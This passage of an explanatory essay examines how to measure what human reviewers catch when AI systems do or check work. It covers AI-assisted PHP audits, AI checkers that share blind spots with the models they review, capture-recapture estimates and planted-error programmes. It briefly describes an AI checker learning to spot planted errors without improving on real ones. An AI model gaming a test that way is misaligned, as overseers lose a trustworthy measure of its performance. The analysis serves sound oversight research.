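In 2024, the security company Quarkslab spent two months auditing PHP, using manual code review and tests. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) notes that the budget limited what the audit could cover. The audit produced 27 findings, 17 of them related to security, according to heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*. While fixing one of these, a PHP developer noticed the first signs of the memory problem. The team suspected an attacker might be able to use it, but nobody could show how.

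The team then spent months failing to agree on a fix. Each option had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software, and the team decided by consensus. The PHP Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure". The human check caught the error, but the people responsible did not act on it.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that Calif began its audit with GPT-5.6 Sol on July 30, 2026, and found a way to exploit the problem within days. Calif reported a working attack on August 11, and fixing the flaw became the PHP Foundation's top priority. For this flaw, the AI-assisted audit mattered less for noticing the problem than for proving that it was dangerous. The proof was difficult; researchers at the security company Wiz, which found both flaws independently, described "an exceptionally complex chain of steps".

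A person's memory also seems to have helped. Calif had not expected to find anything critical, because other teams had already audited PHP extensively with AI. It made the discovery after asking questions based on Esser's 2004 finding.

People can put such memories into files. For another project, described in Calif's *MAD Bugs*, the firm gave Claude about 20 old security reports on one PHP function and had it sort them into types of bug to look for. Claude then found a 21-year-old flaw.

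The false alarms are less well known than the discoveries. Between July 1 and mid-October, the PHP security team published 15 security flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The team attributes the growth in reports to AI-assisted research, though not all of the useless ones necessarily came from AI. AI helps the team test and group the reports, but a person makes every decision.

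The PHP audits also don't give a catch rate for AI, because nobody knows how many flaws remain. Any such rate would also have to count the earlier AI audits, which evidently did not expose the danger. The case shows that AI can find errors that people had failed to find or take seriously, but not that a single AI audit is likely to find most of them.

### Accounts, papers and scans

There is less evidence from outside software. *AuditBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on real financial tables combined with invented transactions. The models identified errors in the financial statements when they could compare the statements with the company's past transactions. They were much worse at explaining the errors and citing the accounting standard each one broke, and they struggled to complete a whole audit or correct the statements.

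Those models are more than a year old, and their successors probably explain errors better. The weakness matters because auditors have to persuade management to correct the errors they find, and management can easily overrule a checker that can't identify which rule an entry breaks.

AI has caught errors that human checkers missed in scientific publishing and radiology, as in GPTZero's scan of NeurIPS papers and the alerts in German breast screening. Neither case shows what share of all errors the AI found, and each program looked for only one kind. A search for invented references won't reveal that a trial assigned its patients badly, the flaw that the BMJ's reviewers were best at finding.

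In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, software engineers checked the same material as AI agents and a researcher, and found more broken tasks, especially ones whose tests would accept an incomplete solution.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

The main technical objection to AI checkers is that they may overlook the same errors as the AI that did the work. Suppose a model writes code with 100 bugs, then reviews its own work and removes 60. A second AI reviewer can help only with the remaining 40. The first model missed these both when writing the code and when checking it, so they are not a random sample of the original bugs.

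Suppose a project can choose between three reviewers. One is a model much like the first, one is a model whose mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, and one is a person who is a mediocre reviewer but whose mistakes are also unrelated:

| Second reviewer | Catch rate on planted bugs | Caught of the 40 left | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar model | 60% | 4 | 36 |
| Unrelated model | 60% | 24 | 16 |
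| Person | 30% | 12 | 28 |

In this invented example, the two models score equally well on a test with planted bugs, and the person scores half as well. But of the bugs that remain after another check, the person catches three times as many as the similar model. An AI checker's test score may therefore be a poor guide to what it adds, because the usual catch rate covers all errors, including those that another check has already removed.

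A model that reviews another model's code could miss a mistake because it misreads the request in the same way. For the late-fee function, a developer asks for a fee "after 30 days". The model takes this to mean more than 30 days, writes `>`, and writes a test that expects no fee on day 30. A second copy of the model reads the request the same way, sees that the code and the test agree, and approves them. But the finance team has always charged from day 30, so both the code and the test are wrong.

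Starting the reviewer in a fresh context, where it sees the code but not the reasoning behind it, should help with some mistakes because the author's explanation can't mislead it. Radiologists similarly disagreed with a colleague more often when they could not see the colleague's report. But a fresh copy of the same model would still tend to read "after 30 days" the same way the first copy did.

A model from another company has had different training, so it should share fewer mistakes with the model it checks. It may still share many, since AI companies train their models on much of the same public text. Projects in Zhong and colleagues' data seldom used one company's model to check another's. In 94% of the 928 conversations in which an AI agent reviewed AI-written code, the agent was reviewing its own work.

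AI reviews of AI-written code were of some use. Related code changes followed 30.9% of them, compared with 24.5% of AI reviews of human-written code. However, an AI author may be more likely to follow a comment whether or not it is right.

The PHP audits suggest that different teams using AI can find the same flaws and miss the same flaws. Many teams had searched the code without exposing the memory flaw. Then The PHP Foundation received reports of the same root cause from Calif and OpenAI on the same day, and from Wiz 13 days later. Calif and OpenAI may both have used OpenAI's models, or the newest models may have become good enough at about the same time. Either way, the three reports revealed fewer flaws than three unrelated searches might have. The weak tests in SWE-Bench Pro may be another example, because an AI agent that would have written the same incomplete solution may not notice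 that a test accepts it.

People also share blind spots. In most of the women in Norway who later had an interval cancer, neither of two radiologists had flagged anything, though some of those tumours were not yet visible. But two radiologists have at least trained on different patients, unlike two copies of a model, whose training is identical.

### Errors that are not in the files

Even a perfect reader of documents would miss some errors. The firm with the cleaning invoice shows what a checker needs in addition:

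| Error | What the checker needs | What an AI agent would need |
|---|---|---|
| The entry reads $8,400 instead of $4,800 | The invoice | Nothing more |
| The window-cleaning bill is missing | A memory of earlier months | Last year's accounts |
| The firm agreed to pay only $3,600 | News of the telephone call | Somebody to ask and a reason to ask |
| A manager wants the $4,800 paid anyway | Authority to refuse | Permission to stop the payment |

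Memory is the easiest need to meet. The models in AuditBench used past transactions to find errors, and Claude used past security reports to find the old PHP flaw. But more records are not always enough. One developer told Newman and colleagues about working in a collection of more than 22,000 projects, where an AI tool may not find the one that shows how the team does things. Others said AI copies outdated patterns from old code because it can't tell which examples the team still follows. Writing this knowledge down for the AI tools was among the practices developers found most helpful.

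An agent with access to email would find a discount that somebody had confirmed in writing, but the office manager agreed this one by telephone, so the agent would have to ask. Asking is technically easy, but the agent needs a reason to ask about this invoice and not the others. If the firm receives 400 invoices a month and the agent asks about every one, the office manager gets about 20 questions each working day and will soon answer yes without thinking. A bookkeeper who noticed that nobody had emptied the bins one week would ask only about the cleaners' invoice.

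The agent also needs people to answer it. In Zhong and colleagues' data, between 85% and 87% of the reviews started by an AI agent ended after its first comment. Some of those comments needed no reply, and a direct question might get more attention than a suggestion. But people may feel less obliged to answer a program than a colleague they will see again.

An AI reviewer's authority depends partly on its permissions. The agents that Chowdhury and Ferdous studied could comment on a pull request but did not approve or block it on their own. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that offered to move some changes into a separate pull request, then replied that it could not create one. A company could change both permissions in a few minutes.

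Whether an agent should be allowed to refuse work depends on how often it raises false alarms. If an agent blocked a change every time it had a suggestion, most delays would be over things that authors saw no need to alter. Someone would need the power to overrule the agent, and a busy manager might use that power as readily as companies waive audit adjustments.

An agent can make itself harder to overrule by proving that it is right. Proof finally got the PHP developers to act on a memory problem they had known about for two years. Software is unusually easy to test this way, because anyone can run an attack and see that it works. The cleaning invoice can't be tested like this, because the only evidence is the word of the two people who were on the phone.

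## How to measure what a human check catches

Before a company removes a reviewer or hands the review to an AI system, it should find out which errors only that reviewer catches. It can adapt the methods researchers have used, starting with those that let no extra errors through. The cheapest is to record what people correct. The record can't show what share of errors people catch, but it shows what a replacement would have to notice and supplies realistic errors for later tests.

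### A log of interventions

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a record of this kind for companies that use AI in their own research. For each piece of AI-generated work, the company would note whether and how a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, what defects the work had, how severe they were and when someone found them. An accounts department could use the same list and add what made the checker look and what they had to know to see the problem. These two additions help separate the errors a program could also catch from those that need a person.

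For the firm with the cleaning invoice, a month's log might include these entries:

| What happened | What made the checker look | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor changed $8,400 to $4,800 | Comparison with the invoice | Against the stated task |
| The supervisor moved the warehouse's cleaning cost out of head office | Knowledge of how the firm keeps its books | Against local practice |
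| The bookkeeper asked about the cleaners, and $4,800 became $3,600 | Full bins during one week | Against facts outside the document |
| The bookkeeper added the cost of window cleaning | The usual bill had not arrived | By omission |
| A clerk attached the invoice and replaced the word "services" | The auditor's questions last spring | By making later work harder |

The log should include questions even when they change nothing. If the bookkeeper asks ten questions a month and one changes a figure, all ten should be in the log. Otherwise the firm can't compare the bookkeeper with an AI agent that asks about every invoice.

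Changes without a comment are easy to find by using software to compare the first draft with the final version, but the reasons for them are harder to recover. Somebody could pick 20 of these changes at random each month and ask each author what prompted the change, preferably on the day it was made. If the answer is "I reread it", the author corrected their own mistake. If it is "Maria asked me about it at lunch", Maria made an informal check that the review tool did not record.

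The log should also include small errors. Caster's review of accounting research describes a simulation in which Turner (1997) put errors into six accounts. The errors were too small to matter even when added together, but they still substantially changed some of the company's financial ratios, especially those measuring profitability.

People won't fill in a long form for every correction. A complete log for one week in each month is probably more useful than a patchy one for the whole year, as long as the chosen weeks include some month-ends. Two people should also classify a sample of the entries separately, since the kinds of correction overlap.

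### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

A log lists only the errors somebody found, but two independent reviewers can give a rough idea of how many remain. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from biology. Researchers catch some animals, mark them and let them go. If many of the animals in a second catch already have marks, the population is probably small. *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates the method's introduction to software inspection to 1992. Each reviewer's list of errors takes the place of a day's catch:

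estimated total = errors A found × errors B found ÷ errors both found

Suppose A finds 30 errors, B finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. A found 18 of the 24 errors B found, or 75%. If A also found 75% of all the errors, the total is 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40. The two lists contain 36 different errors, so about four are on neither list.

The estimate is imprecise. *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections* (Thelin, Petersson and Runeson, 2002) recommends giving a range as well as a single number. In this example, an approximate 95% confidence interval reaches 45 errors, so A and B could have missed as many as nine.

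A bigger problem is that reviewers tend to find the same easy errors. Suppose there are 50 easy errors and 50 hard ones, and each of two reviewers has an 80% chance of finding any easy error and a 20% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each finds 50 errors, and 34 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 74, which suggests that the reviewers missed eight errors when they actually missed 34.

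Errors that neither reviewer could have noticed don't affect the estimate. If the work also contained 20 errors that only the office manager could recognise, neither reviewer's list would change and the formula would still give 74. So two reviewers who work only from the files can't estimate how many errors conflict with facts that aren't in the files.

The estimate can also be too high. If A mostly finds errors in the code and B mostly finds misunderstandings of the request, their lists will overlap very little, even if together they find nearly everything. False alarms also raise the estimate. If six of A's 30 errors in the first example were false alarms that B did not report, removing them would lower the estimated total from 40 to 32. Someone therefore has to verify each reported error and decide which entries on the two lists describe the same one. The reviewers must also work without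 seeing each other's comments, because copying increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested several versions of the method on real inspections of software requirements documents with a known number of defects. The estimates were generally too low, and no version was accurate enough to be useful with fewer than four inspectors. The researchers recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Its estimates were typically 27% too low with three inspectors and more accurate with four or more.

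Few companies will have four people review the same work. For two reviewers, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, recommend a small correction by the statistician Chapman:

estimated total = (A's errors + 1) × (B's errors + 1) ÷ (shared errors + 1) − 1

This gives 39.8 in the first example, and it still works when the lists share no errors, where the simple formula would divide by zero. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated 48 situations with different inspectors and defects. The median estimate ranged from exactly right to 93% too low. The correction still led to better decisions about reinspecting documents than the usual practice of never reinspecting them. A company can reasonably treat a high estimate as a warning, but can't take a low one as evidence that the work is clean.

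Asking reviewers how much they think they missed takes less work. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors' own estimates had a median error of zero, which means only that they guessed too high about as often as too low. In an earlier experiment, auditors were also as confident in wrong memories as in accurate ones.

### Two checks in a row

This formula gives the number of errors that get past two checks:

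escaped errors = errors present × chance that the first check misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed

As the example of the two AI reviewers showed, the last figure can differ greatly from a reviewer's overall miss rate. Take 100 bugs, of which automated tests catch 60. Two reviewers can each find 50 of the 100 when they see all of them, but not the same 50:

| | Found among the 60 that tests catch | Found among the 40 that tests miss | Escaped after tests and review |
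|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer X | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Reviewer Y | 42 | 8 | 32 |

Reviewer Y is good at finding the bugs that the tests would have caught, but misses 80% of the rest. If the company multiplied the two overall miss rates, it would expect 20 bugs to escape with either reviewer (100 × 0.4 × 0.5).

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out the theory and applied it to an experiment on railway signalling software. Computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs. The results cover 27 students who read the code and 36 who ran tests on it. Some faults were much easier to find by reading, and others by testing. One fault was missed by 15% of the readers and 94% of the testers, and another by 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers.

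The readers missed 43% of the faults on average, and the testers missed 48%. From these results, Littlewood and colleagues calculated what two people working one after the other would miss:

| Combination | Faults both would miss |
|---|---|
| Two readers | 24.4% |
| Two testers | 30.6% |
| One reader and one tester | 18.9% |

Although testers did worse than readers, a reader and a tester together would have caught more faults than two readers. If all the faults had been equally hard to find, two readers would have missed about 18% of them. They would have missed 24%, because a fault that one reader misses is likely to be hard for the next reader too.

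These are calculations from people who worked separately, and the experiment had only 16 faults, so the percentages won't apply elsewhere. But the principle is useful. A company choosing a second checker should measure each candidate on errors the first check missed, not on a general test.

### Planting errors in routine work

The experiments with planted errors were one-off tests, but a company can plant errors continuously in ordinary work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar program that the Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence mainly for the city's police, began in 2015. The center plants test cases with known answers to see whether its analysts get them right.

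To create a test drink-driving case, the laboratory's quality staff buy blood with a known alcohol concentration and remove the supplier's label. They put the vials in a standard police kit with an invented name and driving licence number, and the kit reaches the analyst in the usual way. The quality staff are separate from the analysts and keep the expected answers. They submitted 973 test cases by the end of 2018. The laboratory completed 901, and analysts recognised only 51 as tests.

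The disguise matters because people may work differently when they know they are being tested, a concern *Blind testing in firearms* also raises. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which forensic laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on announced ones.

Houston also keeps its invented cases out of state and national records. Staff volunteers supply fingerprints, which the laboratory registers under false names in the local database only. The invented crimes are burglaries, car thefts and similar offences, because the laboratory searches prints from these only in the local database.

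An accounts department could plant errors taken from its own error log, such as an invoice with two digits swapped. One person would keep a list of the planted errors and correct them all before the firm paid anybody. To measure what a reviewer adds, that person should choose errors that the automated checks have missed.

A company can test for some errors that outside researchers find almost impossible to plant. The next time a supplier agrees to a discount by telephone, the office manager could wait until just before the payment date to mention it. The check has worked if the bookkeeper asks about the invoice before then, and the firm pays the right amount either way. The company would learn more about informal checks from a few such cases a year than from hundreds of swapped digits.

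The planted errors may be harder or easier than ordinary ones. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, show how to correct for this by sorting the cases into classes. Their invented but realistic example is a radiologist who reads mammograms with software that marks suspicious areas:

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
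| The software misses | 7% | 41% |
| The radiologist misses, when the software is right | 14% | 40% |
| The radiologist misses, when the software is wrong | 18% | 90% |
| The radiologist misses overall | 14.3% | 60.5% |

If 20% of the cancers in a trial are difficult, the radiologist will miss 23.5% of all the cancers. If only 10% are difficult in ordinary practice, the figure falls to 18.9%, although neither the radiologist nor the software has changed. A company using planted errors can adjust for this kind of difference by measuring the catch rate for each kind of error and weighting it by how common that kind is in real work.

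The example also shows where better software would help. Making the software ten times less likely to miss easy cancers would lower the share of cancers the radiologist misses in practice only from 18.9% to 18.7%, because the radiologist usually finds the easy ones anyway. The same improvement on difficult cancers would lower it to 17.1%. Strigini and colleagues warn that the calculation works best for small changes, because the radiologist might behave differently if the software became much more reliable or cancers much more common.

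### Re-reviewing silent approvals

To estimate how many errors silent approvals let through, a company can have a second person review a random sample of the approved changes without being told who approved them. The reviewer should also get some changes that experts have already examined closely and found sound, to measure how often the reviewer objects to good work. METR corrected for the same problem with its human patches.

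Changes can be selected at random even if some have a higher chance of selection than others. Suppose a company silently approved 900 small changes and 100 changes to its payment system, then re-reviewed 30 of each and found serious bugs in one small change and three payment changes. Each small change in the sample represents 30 small changes, and each payment change represents about 3.3. The company should estimate that about 40 of the 1,000 changes have serious bugs. If it ignored the different sampling rates, it would estimate about 67.

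Finding no failures in a small sample is not very reassuring. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if 5% of the work would fail, it takes 45 random audits to have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. By the same calculation, it takes 230 audits if 1% would fail and about 2,300 if 0.1% would.

Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing AI companies by having the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to an independent auditor. Those people may use AI to navigate the files but not to answer the auditor's questions. The same method could work for silent approvals, since a reviewer who read a change last week should be able to say what it does and what might break. But this method measures understanding rather than errors caught, and a reviewer can understand a change well and still miss a bug in it.

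### Withholding a check

A software company could withhold review at random, as MASAI did with its second reading. A computer would send each small, easily reversible change either to a reviewer or straight to the automated tests.

Whether to tell the authors in advance depends on what the company wants to learn. If they don't know, the company measures what the reviewer catches when authors work as usual. If they do know, the result also includes any extra care they take, which is closer to what would happen if the company abolished the review.

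A company can learn much of this without letting errors through. The reviewer checks everything but puts the findings in a sealed note, while the work passes through all the other checks. Somebody opens the note before anyone uses the work. Any real error in the note that nobody else has found is a unique catch, and the company corrects it in time. The usual double reading gave women in the Spanish screening trial a similar safeguard.

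The sealed note delays the work, and it can't include errors that would have come to light only in use. If the reviewer usually helps colleagues by asking questions early on, the note also takes that help away. But it is a sensible first step for work that is too risky for real withholding.

If the company actually withholds the human check, it has to wait long enough for errors to appear. For bookkeeping, that means at least until the next annual audit. For software, the 30-day window in the study of open-source fixes would miss a bug in a report that runs once a year. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends tracking how long defects take to surface as well as how many there are.

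Both groups also need the same length of follow-up. A company that reviewed its work until March, stopped in April and compared the two periods in June would probably find fewer errors in the unreviewed work because people had less time to notice them.

### Why rare errors need large samples

Serious errors are usually rare, which makes withholding expensive. A standard formula gives the number of items needed in each group:

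*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the share of items with an escaped error when the check is in place, and *p*₂ is the share without it. The number 7.85 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If removing the check doubles the number of escaped errors, the company needs:

| Escaped errors with the check | Without the check | Items in each group |
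|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 23,500 |

A team that merges 300 changes a month would need over a year for the second experiment and 13 years for the third. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 0.1% to 0.12%, would take about 430,000 items in each group. Most companies therefore can't show by experiment that removing a check is safe when the errors it prevents are rare and severe. A small trial that finds no difference is weak evidence of safety, and the harm from one such error may matter more than the trial's result.

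Three methods reduce the number of items needed, but each has a drawback. Several companies could pool their results, but their reviewers and work will differ. A company could count all errors instead of only serious ones, but a reviewer who catches many spelling mistakes may catch few security flaws. Planting errors is the most efficient method, because every item then contains something to find. Distinguishing a catch rate of 50% from one of 70% takes only about 90 planted errors for each checker. But this compares the checkers only on errors the company thought to plant, which may not include the ones it most needs to prevent.

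### Changing the evaluations

These methods measure the people in a workflow. Model evaluations could also better reflect the conditions those people work in. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* lists several features of real research that benchmarks don't fully capture, including ambiguous goals, long time spans, coordination between projects and messy feedback.

One change would be to leave facts out of the files. The test designer could copy real cases from a company's log instead of imagining them. For the cleaning invoice, the designer could leave out any note of the discount, add a complaint about full bins to the office's repair list, and let the model question a simulated office manager. The test would also include 19 correct invoices. The score should count questions as well as errors, because a model that asks about all 20 invoices will find the discount but waste 19 questions. Accountants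 should take the same test to show whether the complaint is a fair clue.

Tests could also run longer, as AccountingBench did. Evaluators could run each test twice, once with the model alone and once with an accountant correcting the books at each month-end. The difference between the final balances would measure the effect of the monthly check. The model may need only hours, but the accountant's time is expensive, and the company may have moved on to a newer model before the results are ready.

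*Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together, with rules fixed in advance for what the people may do. These rules affect how the result should be interpreted. If the person mainly reviews the AI's work and the pair does better than the AI alone, the review is probably adding something. If the person and the AI just divide the tasks, the result can't be used to judge the review.

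Finally, the people who have to use the work could judge it. An auditor could judge bookkeeping when examining the accounts the following spring. A programmer could judge code when changing it six months later, while the evaluators record how long the change takes. This would detect errors that make later work harder, which graders easily overlook when the work has just been finished. As in METR's study, the judges should also receive human work that isn't labelled as such.

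### Costs, limits and targets

Even the simpler methods take working time. If a company merges 1,000 changes a month and re-reviews 5% of them at half an hour each, it spends 25 hours a month, not counting the time needed to check whether the reported bugs are real. If the company's reviewers are already overloaded, that time comes out of ordinary review. Measurement may be worthwhile only for the checks that the company is thinking of removing.

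A company should never withhold a check for an experiment if the resulting errors could injure someone or affect customers who never agreed to the risk, and it may not withhold one that the law requires. Medical trials need ethical approval and a rule for stopping early if patients are being harmed. Staff should know that the company plants errors, even if they don't know where. A log also records colleagues' mistakes and private remarks, and people will stop making entries if their manager uses it against them. Bodkin and colleagues would keep the results of their audits out of performance reviews for a similar reason.

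Measuring a check can also change how reviewers do it. If a company rewards reviewers for the number of errors they report, they have a reason to report trivial ones, as the students who reviewed Java programs for a grade did. If the company instead sets a normal range for that number, Briand and colleagues warn that inspectors may stop looking once they have found an acceptable number of defects.

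Planted errors can be abused in the same way. Many airports project pictures of weapons and bombs into X-ray images of luggage and use the results to decide which security officers need more training. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some of these pictures look artificial, which may undermine the method. An officer who learns to recognise the fakes could score well and still miss a real bomb.

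An AI checker could go wrong in the same way if its vendor trained it on the errors a company plants. The company should keep those errors from the vendor and replace them regularly. It should also compare the checker's scores with the errors that customers and auditors find later. If the checker catches more planted errors every year but customers report as many real ones as before, it has probably learned to spot planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.
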